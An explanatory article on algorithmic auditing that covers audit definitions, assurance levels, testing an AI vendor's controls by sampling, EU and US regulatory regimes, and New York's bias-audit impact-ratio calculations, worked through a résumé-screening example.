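# Algorithmic audits and audit trails: what auditors check, what AI systems must record, and who sets the standard for auditors

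## What an algorithmic audit is

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, is a systematic check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Companies commission audits of software that ranks job applicants, prices insurance or recommends videos. Regulators, journalists and academics carry out others, often without the company's consent. AI auditing takes its general vocabulary from older forms of auditing. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of gathering objective evidence and using it to judge how far an organisation meets the criteria.

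Suppose an employer screens 600 applicants, 400 men and 200 women, with a résumé-scoring model from an outside vendor. The model scores each résumé, and recruiters interview the people above a cut-off. A firm, the auditor, then examines this arrangement. The auditee, the organisation being examined, could be the employer, which set the cut-off, or the vendor, which built the model and holds most of the technical records. The intended users, as accountants call the people who will rely on the audit report, might be the employer's managers, a city agency or the applicants themselves. The subject matter is whatever the auditor examines, such as the 600 scores, the vendor's testing procedure or the employer's rules for overriding a score. The criteria are the standards the auditor judges it against, such as a legal limit on how far selection rates for men and women may differ, or the vendor's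 own claim that the model is equally accurate for both. Evidence is any verifiable information that bears on the criteria, from the scores to what recruiters tell the auditor. The auditor compares evidence with a criterion to reach a finding, then weighs all the findings to reach an overall conclusion.

Misunderstanding what an audit examined can cause a good deal of trouble. An auditor can truthfully report that a vendor followed its testing procedure even though the employer's cut-off excludes most of the women who apply. The report is accurate, but an applicant may read it as a judgment of the hiring itself.

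Auditors work from samples and in limited time, so they cannot remove all doubt about their conclusions. Accountants therefore distinguish two levels of assurance, meaning the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its readers. The levels come from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reproduces in *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of approving incorrect information to an acceptably low level, then states that the employer's selection figures are correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the figures are wrong.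 At either level, the auditor can check the employer's calculation or do the calculation independently.

A hurried reader could take the positive and negative wordings for the same verdict. An auditor who had checked very little could honestly use the negative wording. That is presumably why the standard requires even limited assurance to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

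### Where an audit ends and other checks begin

Many people use "audit" more loosely. *Auditing algorithms*, published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, uses it as an umbrella term for everything from a review of governance policies to an inspection of data and code. The narrower sense is worth keeping because readers tend to assume that an audit means somebody applied a standard and reached a verdict.

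*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. It did not count papers that studied fairness or safety in the abstract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the developers of the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system. If a laboratory publishes a model's score of 71% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and nobody has said what score would be good enough, that is an evaluation but not an audit, because there is no expectation to assess the model against. Accountants have a comparable category, agreed-upon procedures, in which a practitioner runs specified tests and reports the results without giving any assurance. Similarly, the DRCF takes the view that audits without commonly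 agreed standards can provide advice but not assurance.

A small change would turn the benchmark into an audit, though. If the vendor had advertised a score of 80% and an outsider reran the test to check, the advertised score would be the criterion and the same 1,000 answers would be evidence. The distinction between a benchmark and an audit is also less clear than it looks, since Birhane and colleagues accept expectations as vague as a list of ethical principles.

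Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or coaxing it into misbehaviour, to find its failures. It usually produces a list of failures, but a team may find none. For example, outsiders might test a model for three weeks and report no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a similar sample conclusion for the lowest of its four levels of assurance. The paper treats red-teaming as one method among several, alongside document review and interviews with key staff. It counts the whole exercise as an audit, but concedes that standards in some other fields would not. The concession is significant because, at that level, the auditor takes the company's statements mostly at face value and could not detect deliberate concealment.

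In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out whom a system might harm and what it will do about it, usually before launch. Auditors also test systems before deployment, as *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out, so the more important difference is who is judging what. Suppose the employer writes an impact assessment of the résumé model, and an outside firm confirms that the assessment covers every topic the law lists. The firm has performed an audit, because it applied a statutory criterion and reached a conclusion, but it audited a document and did not test whether women fare worse under the model.

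Certification causes a similar confusion. A certifying body decides whether to grant a certificate based on an audit, and the certificate then stays valid for a period. The vendor may hold a valid certificate for how it manages AI development even though it retrained the résumé model last week. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. An employer who produces the vendor's certificate has shown that an audit took place, but not that anyone has examined the current model.

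Inspections by regulators are the hardest to distinguish from audits, and the distinction may not be worth much effort. Australia's competition regulator inspected the ranking algorithm of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that it favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rooms. This was an audit within an investigation, since it had a target, evidence and a legal criterion. The DRCF lists it among investigations that involved an algorithmic audit, and ISO likewise classes regulatory audits as third-party audits. The difference is that a regulator can then open a case and seek a penalty, whereas an auditor's report is, according to Diakopoulos, information that other people have to understand and act on.

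### Who does the auditing

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organization being audited. In a first-party audit, the vendor's own audit staff, or others acting on its behalf, examine the résumé model. In a second-party audit, the employer examines the vendor as its supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certifier or a public authority, conducts the audit.

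AI researchers use the same words differently. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) call an audit by a paid contractor second-party and reserve "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the target. Birhane and colleagues use the same test to divide auditors into internal and external, so even the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to engage count as internal. A firm paid by the vendor to audit the résumé model could therefore be third-party, second-party or internal, depending on whose definitions are used.

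The labels have commercial value, and their use has already been disputed in the hiring industry. Researchers under contract to pymetrics, a company that sells candidate screening, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. As Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount, pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. It is safest to reserve "third-party" for an outsider with no stake in the result, although people can still disagree about whether a fee counts as a stake.

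Inside a company, the people who build or run a system check it every day. When a product team examines its own model, Diakopoulos prefers to call the work evaluation or assurance rather than an audit. Compliance and risk staff write the rules and monitor whether product teams follow them. Internal audit is separate from both groups and examines how well the whole arrangement works, including the compliance staff. ISO wants internal auditors to be independent of the function they audit wherever feasible, but accepts that a small organisation may not be able to do this.

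An internal audit lead at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that "the safest place for us to live is in risk and compliance", but that it is also the worst place, because the people who own the models hate working with that department. Access is a great advantage for internal auditors, but their findings seldom reach outsiders. Amazon is a rare exception. It made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that the algorithm discriminated against women.

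### From airline screens to legal duties

Histories of the field usually begin with SABRE, the computer reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM and launched in 1960. Travel agents used it to book flights on many airlines and tended to pick the first flight listed. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how a group at American practised what the airline's staff called "screen science", choosing sorting criteria that pushed American's own flights to the top, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

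*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditors, credits the discovery to an audit. Sandvig and colleagues instead write that travel agents and competitors noticed the pattern, and that antitrust investigations followed. The remedy was disclosure, with no requirement to check the algorithm afterwards.

Algorithmic audits also have roots in social science. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the first audit studies to activist research in the 1940s and 1950s, while Sandvig and colleagues credit economists at the US housing department, who tested for racial discrimination in the 1970s. In a typical study, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and count the replies. The employers do not know they are taking part. Sandvig and colleagues proposed using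 the method on internet platforms. Their audits would usually examine one particular company, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords.

Algorithmic auditing draws on both financial auditing and field experiments, which probably explains much of the disagreement over definitions. A financial auditor has a client, a contract and a professional standard, while an auditor in the field-experiment tradition has none of these and may need to work unnoticed.

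The best-known press audit belongs to the second tradition. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. ProPublica had to choose its own criterion for fairness, and that choice was not neutral. Reid Blackman, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system cannot be fair by every metric at once, so someone has to make an ethical decision about which metric suits the case.

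Legislators then began to make audits compulsory. In 2021, New York City passed the first US law requiring independent audits of automated hiring tools. It took effect in 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms. In 2026, Illinois extended the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its SB 315, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls for yearly audits under "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

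It is doubtful that such standards exist for AI. In the first broad survey of the field, a 2022 study, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed leading practitioners and collected 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Of these, 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and the rest mostly built their own. More than three-quarters assessed accuracy and fairness, while about half looked at the engineering process or at whether people had a way to report harm. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results, though 82% favoured disclosure in principle. Four in five had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

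Several of these figures rest on answers from fewer than fifty people, most of the 152 respondents were in the United States, and the survey predates the start of compulsory audits in New York. The gap between what auditors endorsed and what they did is wide enough to be credible despite these limits. Auditors also disagreed about what a bias audit should examine. Of all respondents, 74% rejected the idea that it should look only at outcomes and ignore the code and method behind them, but only 33% of first-party auditors rejected it.

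For the 600 applicants, those disagreements are about what the auditor checks, which records the auditor uses, and whose standards apply to the model and to the auditor's own work. The auditor could check the scores, the cut-off, the recruiters' habits or the vendor's procedures. The vendor holds some of the records, the employer holds others, and perhaps nobody kept the rest.

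## How auditors test an organisation's controls

Auditors rarely have time to test every version of a model that changes every week, so they may instead examine the organisation's controls, the procedures and technical measures that should prevent or catch failures. Suppose the vendor in the hiring example requires a reviewer to compare the résumé model's results for men and women, and sign the comparison, before it releases any update. If the rule is sensible and staff follow it, the auditor has some reason to trust updates that no outsider has tested.

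Two frameworks describe this kind of work. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out an internal audit that a company runs before it launches a product, with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the team worked at Google, and they illustrated the stages with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a child abuse screening tool. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* for outside auditors who have to report publicly on whether a system complies with a law. All six worked for BABL AI, a firm that had used the framework for paid bias audits since 2022. They therefore know the practical problems but also have a commercial interest in such audits, which they acknowledge.

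### Planning the work and gathering evidence

The auditor and the client first agree on the scope and the criteria. For the résumé model, the scope might be every update released between January and December, and the criterion might be the vendor's own rule about signed reviews. An auditor could test a frontier developer's safety framework (its written rules for handling dangerous models) in much the same way.

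Lam and colleagues want criteria that an auditor can verify and that leave no doubt about whether the auditee has met them. "The vendor takes fairness seriously" would not qualify. They wrote fourteen criteria for New York City's hiring law: eight on the statistical comparison of groups, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The law required only the statistics, so a client could fairly object to the other six. Lam and colleagues included them because they doubt that a company with nobody accountable for bias will produce a reliable calculation.

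Internal auditors often have no outside rule to test against, so Raji and colleagues suggest using the company's published AI principles as criteria. They concede that critics find such principles vague, and a company can also choose principles it already meets.

Next, the auditor maps the system from its data sources to the final decision and finds out who is responsible for each part. Raji and colleagues borrow a technique from aerospace called failure modes and effects analysis, in which staff list the ways a design could foreseeably fail and the consequences of each failure. The list shows where to test hardest. If the smile detector fails, someone misses a photograph, and this may happen more often to people with autism. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The vendor's map of the résumé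 model might stop at the score, so the auditor would have to extend it to the employer's cut-off and the recruiters' screens, where applicants lose interviews.

The auditor then asks for design documents, test results, datasheets that describe where training data came from, and model cards that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Even a routine document can reveal a problem. For example, the datasheet for the smile detector's training photographs showed a tolerable balance of women and men, but 77.8% of the people were 45 or younger.

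Some documents will be missing. Raji and colleagues would let internal auditors either have the product team write them retrospectively or write the documents themselves. Documents written this late will help the next auditor, but they are weak evidence for the current one. A design rationale written during an audit records what people remember by then, and an auditor who writes it is relying on their own work.

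Interviews fill some of the gaps, and Raji and colleagues recommend holding them throughout the development process, because decisions that each make sense on their own can combine badly. Lam and colleagues give an example from hiring. Suppose an auditor learns from a risk assessment that recruiters see candidates in pages, and that people on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. That auditor should tell the colleague who is checking the statistics, because if the vendor counts everyone above the cut-off as selected, its selection rates for men and women may look equal even when most of the women are on later pages.

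Lam and colleagues suggest that auditors verify what staff tell them by examining official communication logs or watching an employee rerun a calculation.

By this point the auditor should know which controls to test. For the résumé model, they might include these:

| Layer | Control | Evidence that people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A named person or committee is responsible for bias and can block a release | Minutes of a meeting that delayed or changed a release |
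| Training data | Staff record where résumés came from and check which groups are missing | Dated checks of the data behind the current version |
| Model development | Every update needs a signed bias review | Signed reviews matched to released versions |
| Deployment | The employer's managers must approve any change to the cut-off | The history of the cut-off, with approvals |
| Human oversight | Recruiters can override a score and have time to do so | The number of overrides and the reasons for them |
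| Monitoring | The vendor compares selection rates monthly and has a set trigger for action | Past alerts and what staff did about them |
| Complaints | Rejected applicants can ask a person to look again | A sample of complaints, followed to their outcome |

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. If recruiters overrode none of the 600 scores, they may have agreed with all of them, or they may have stopped reading résumés. The auditor would need to watch a few recruiters at work to find out.

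### A good rule and a rule that people follow

A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the failure it targets whenever people followed it. It operates effectively if people followed it throughout the audit period. Lam and colleagues assess design and operation separately. One of their criteria requires the auditee to define the duties of whoever is accountable for bias, and another requires evidence that this person or committee carried out those duties before the audit began. Without the second criterion, a company could pass this part of the audit with a committee it had set up a week earlier.

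To test the design of the signed review, the auditor follows one update from the first code change to its release, asking what the reviewer sees and what happens if the reviewer refuses to sign. Suppose the reviewer compares the pass rates of men and women at the vendor's default cut-off of 70, but the employer interviews only people who score above 85. Every review could be complete and on time but still miss a large gap at 85, and the auditor would not find this problem by checking more signatures.

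The reviewer's position matters too. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) for banks uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A junior analyst whose manager is paid to release updates quickly has little independence or standing. Lam and colleagues took the same idea from the 2011 version when they required the accountable party to have influence over product changes.

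Accountants issue two types of report on service companies' controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six months or a year. An employer can learn from a type 1 report that the vendor's rule existed and made sense on that date, but not whether anyone followed it.

### Sampling the signed reviews

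Suppose the vendor released 300 updates in the year and the review is well designed. The auditor then wants to know how often staff skipped it.

The auditor should take the list of updates from the system that releases them, not from the folder of signed reviews, because an update that skipped the review has no form in the folder. The auditor also decides beforehand what counts as a failure, which should include a missing form, a form for a different version, or a signature dated after the release.

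The auditor then draws 59 updates at random and finds a valid review for every one. If the control fails for a share p of updates, the chance of finding no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5%, this chance is 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 for 58 draws and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048 for 59. So 59 is the smallest sample that would contain no failures less than one time in twenty if the true failure rate were 5% or higher. In this sense, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The probability that this particular vendor's rate is below 5% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor knew about the vendor beforehand.

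If the auditor wants to allow for one failure, the sample must be larger. The chance of at most one failure is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and at a 5% failure rate it first drops below 0.05 when n is 93. The auditor has to choose between the two plans before looking at any forms. An auditor who starts with 59 and adds another 34 only after finding one failure will pass a control with a 5% failure rate about 7.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that the report would imply.

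Even a properly chosen sample of 59 gives only a rough indication of how well a control works. If staff skipped the review for three of the 300 updates, the sample would miss all three about 52% of the time. The test can also fail a control whose failure rate is within the 5% limit. If staff skipped six reviews, a rate of only 2%, the sample would include at least one skipped review about 73% of the time, and the control would fail.

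The arithmetic assumes random draws, so it does not apply if the vendor picks the updates or the auditor takes the latest 59 because they are easiest to find. It also assumes a very long list. With 300 updates, checking slightly fewer than 59 would be enough. With only 20 updates in the year, a single skipped review would already be a 5% failure rate, so the auditor would have to check them all.

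A further assumption, that the process is stable, causes more trouble for AI systems. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of last year's failure rate even if failures came in clusters, but it supports a conclusion about next week's update only if the vendor still works in the same way. Suppose the vendor switched to a new release tool in late November and sent the last 30 of its 300 updates through it. Staff reviewed all 270 earlier updates but missed nine of the last 30. An auditor who reports that the year's failure rate is below 5% is right, because it is 3%, but the failure rate of the process now in use is 30%. A random sample of 59 updates would contain only about six from the new tool, and about 14% of the time it would include none of the nine failures. To be 95% confident that the new process fails less than 5% of the time, the auditor would need to check 23 of those 30 updates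 and find that staff had reviewed every one.

Frequent changes also make it harder to tell which updates are major. Lam and colleagues accept a bias analysis from the past year, or one done after a major update to the tool. If the vendor labels 290 of its 300 updates minor, the model could change a great deal between analyses without breaking that rule. An auditor should therefore sample the labels as well as the reviews, and ask why the vendor labelled each update minor.

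Sampling is sometimes unnecessary. If the release tool is meant to refuse any version without a valid signature, the auditor can try to release an unsigned version and see whether the tool stops it. The auditor then needs to check who can change the tool's settings or bypass it, because one administrator with the right password could defeat the control for every update.

### Weighing deficiencies and reporting them

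If the sample of 59 instead contains two updates with no review, the auditor can no longer conclude that the failure rate is below 5%. At the same level of confidence, the rate could be as high as about 10%.

How much the two missing reviews matter depends on what the updates changed. One may have corrected a typing error on a settings page, while the other may have retrained the model on new data just before it scored the 600 applicants. Raji and colleagues rate each risk as high, mid or low by combining how likely a failure is with how severe it would be. The auditor would also consider whether another control, such as the monthly comparison of selection rates, could have caught the problem. The vendor should run the missing reviews now, because the results may show whether the updates made the model less fair, but a good result would not change the finding that the control had failed.

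Engineers who hear that a model works less well for one group will ask how close to equal is close enough, a question Raji and colleagues raise but cannot settle. Safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate, and Raji and colleagues hope that something similar could develop for ethical risks. Until it does, the auditor and the product team have to agree on a plan, which might mean collecting more varied photographs for the smile detector or cancelling the child abuse tool.

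The framework from Lam and colleagues leaves less room for this kind of bargaining, because a system complies only if the auditee meets every criterion. Good paperwork cannot make up for a bad result, but an otherwise sound system can also fail over a trivial lapse, so it helps that Lam and colleagues want the report to show the verdict on each criterion, along with the overall outcome and the level of assurance. The auditee may correct factual errors in a draft before the auditor publishes the report, whereas the internal report that Raji and colleagues describe goes mainly to management.

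### Three sets of criteria for the same vendor

Whether two missing reviews count as a serious failure also depends on the criteria. Three widely used sets would treat the vendor quite differently.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation has to assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation records which it uses and why it leaves out the others. A company can meet the standard without a certificate, but many pay an outside certifier to audit them. ISO/IEC 42006 is the standard for those certifiers.

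A certifier would probably record the two missing reviews as a nonconformity and ask the vendor to correct the cause. But the standard sets no limit on how far selection rates for men and women may differ, so a review procedure that tolerates a wide gap might pass if the vendor has assessed the risk and documented its reasons for accepting it. The vendor also chooses which parts of its business the management system covers. An employer should read the scope printed on the certificate, which may include the research group but omit the team that configures the model for customers.

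The EU's AI Act is law, and it examines the system itself more closely. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before its provider can sell it. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and automatic logging. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, the type of system determines who does the assessment. Providers of hiring, education and law enforcement systems assess themselves, without any outside body. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, sets out the short procedure they follow. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and later monitoring match the documentation. Two updates without the promised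 reviews would be a mismatch, but only the vendor is obliged to look for it before the product goes on sale.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, face stricter rules. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written to match the law) or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, this body can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and visit the provider's premises. It can access the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It also carries out periodic audits, and the provider must tell it about any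 change that could affect compliance.

AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing assessment procedure for the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this neglects risks specific to AI. Under this route, a system counts as high-risk only if product law already requires an outside assessment of the product, and legislators wrote those laws mostly with other hazards in mind. The argument is persuasive, although Jacobs, Kuch and their two colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves outside assessors and might gain from more outside assessment. They wrote in a personal capacity.

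None of these duties applies yet. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including hiring software and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. These manufacturers can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

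The postponement comes with a grace period. If the vendor puts its résumé model on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that type of system without an assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. Once a system has been assessed, only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, and this excludes changes that the provider planned and documented in advance for a system that keeps learning. For a vendor with 300 updates a year, the need for an assessment therefore depends largely on what counts as a significant change or a substantial modification. The résumé vendor makes that decision itself at first, though a regulator may later review it, whereas for a biometric company under a notified body, that body decides whether a change needs a new assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring software after considering how well self-assessment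 works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

American banks have dealt with similar problems for longer. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which had become a common reference for people who design AI audits. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators expect a bank to validate a model, generally before first use, by examining its design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with what later happened, and then to keep monitoring it. Internal audit checks whether the validation was rigorous but does not repeat it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation, the regulators suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely. A résumé vendor could sensibly do the same for updates that cannot wait for a review.

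Of the three sets, this guidance comes closest to testing what a model does, but it would be a poor fit for the résumé model. It defines model risk by the potential for adverse financial consequences, so harm to rejected applicants counts only if it costs the bank money. Comparing outputs with outcomes is also difficult in hiring, because the employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-moving, which would leave out a résumé screener built on a chatbot model. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems. The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

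### What a clean control audit leaves unproved

Even if the auditor finds a careful, signed review for all 300 updates, the résumé model could still treat women unfairly. The reviewers might have tested it on résumés from the vendor's earlier customers, where few applicants had taken career breaks. If many of the women among this employer's 200 had taken time off to raise children, and the model marks people down for gaps, the reviewers would have missed the problem. The Federal Reserve accepts that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, and that an accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it. Lists of foreseeable failures have the same weakness because they omit failures nobody foresaw.

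The choice of method can widen the gap. Lam and colleagues prefer what they call indirect verification, in which the vendor runs the bias tests and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them impartially. This worry is reasonable, but indirect verification could let an auditor approve the résumé model without ever watching it score a résumé. Lam and colleagues grant that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, and they allow auditors to combine the two methods. For a system that decides who gets an interview, combining them seems worth the extra cost.

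An auditor can also test whether the review catches problems. The simplest test is to count how many updates the reviewers rejected. If they approved all 300, the model may have been consistently good, or the reviewers may have been signing as a formality. If the vendor agrees, a better test is to add deliberately biased versions to the review queue, kept well away from real applicants, and see how many the reviewers stop. Catching nine out of ten would be much better evidence that the review works than signatures alone.

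A failed control also proves little about the model, since the two updates that skipped review may have been fair. Someone has to compare the 600 scores themselves to learn how the 200 women fared against the 400 men.

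## How a bias audit is calculated

New York City's hiring law is the usual reference for comparing scores like these because the city's rules specify the calculation, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. However, New York's State Comptroller has called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

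### What the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if this output substantially assists or replaces human judgment. DCWP reads that condition narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The résumé model qualifies if its cut-off determines who gets an interview. If the employer gave the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, the model would need no audit, even though a low score could still keep someone from getting an interview. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), software that only searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is also exempt.

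The auditor compares men with women, then seven racial and ethnic groups with one another, and finally the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The combinations matter because a tool could treat women and Black applicants well on average but still reject most Black women. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability. A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, involves both, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

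The categories come from a form on which American employers report their workers' race and sex to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting this information, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). New York may therefore have to write the categories into its own rules.

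Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. For each group, the summary must also give the number of applicants, their success rate and the impact ratio, explained below. The employer must keep the summary online for six months after last using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

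Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. DCWP confirms that the law does not require employers to act on the results, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, so a vendor's claim that its tool "passed" a New York bias audit has no fixed meaning. The required calculation is closer to an accountant's agreed-upon procedures, which report findings without giving an opinion, than to an audit that ends with one.

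### The impact ratio and the role of chance

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who move forward divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In the hiring example, 120 of 400 men and 48 of 200 women score above the cut-off. The rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

The résumé model's ratio of 0.80 just meets the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78.

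When a result depends on one person, auditors need to test whether chance could explain it. The usual test starts from the overall pass rate, here 168 out of 600, or 28%. If men and women had the same underlying chance of passing, the typical random gap between their rates would be √(0.28 × 0.72 × (1/400 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.039. The observed gap is 0.06, so z, the gap measured in units of this typical size, is about 1.54. A fair process would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. This gap is not statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires a z of at least 1.96, a level reached by chance about 5% of the time.

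With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the impact ratio is still 0.80, but z rises to about 4.9. A fair process would produce such a gap only about once in a million tries.

The ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how hard the gap would be to explain by chance. Either can mislead when used alone. The results for the original 600 applicants are compatible with an underlying ratio anywhere from about 0.60 to 1.07, so the audit cannot rule out a severe disadvantage for women or a slight advantage. If the model would in the long run pass 30% of men and 24% of women, a sample of this size would show a statistically significant gap only about one time in three. In a large sample, even a modest gap can be significant. If 60% of 4,000 men and 57% of 2,000 women passed, z would be about 2.2, although the ratio would be 0.95.

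The four-fifths rule is also lenient when most people pass. If a basic screen let through 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio would be 0.84, which passes, yet the screen would reject women four times as often as men.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows EEOC guidance and calls a gap adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.80 and z is at least 1.96. Using both tests is more sensible than using either alone, but it still leaves a sharp cutoff. In the larger version of the example, the gap counts as adverse impact if 479 women succeed but not if 480 do. Local Law 144 requires only the ratio.

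Neither number is enough to determine whether the employer broke the law. Under federal law, an employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Conversely, a manager who deliberately rejects one woman because of her sex discriminates unlawfully even if the overall ratio is 1.00.

The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The agency added that other bodies could keep applying them. New York's formula would not change, because the city's own rule defines the impact ratio and does not set 0.80 as a limit.

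### Equal at the median, unequal at the cut-off

For tools that score people, DCWP replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

The median is convenient because a vendor can calculate it without knowing how each customer uses the scores. But few employers interview half of their applicants. The same 600 scores could produce all of these results:

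| Line drawn at | Men above it (of 400) | Women above it (of 200) | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median | 200 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| The employer's cut-off | 120 (30%) | 48 (24%) | 0.80 |
| A shortlist of 60 | 52 (13%) | 8 (4%) | 0.31 |

This happens if women's scores cluster in the middle and men's spread out further, for example because the model gives a large bonus for a qualification that few women in the field hold. Because the résumé model produces scores, an auditor could comply with the rule and publish a ratio of 1.00. The rule sets only minimum calculations, so a careful auditor would also ask each employer for its actual cut-off and publish the ratio at that score. If the employer sometimes changes the cut-off, the auditor could plot the ratio at every possible score.

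### Small groups

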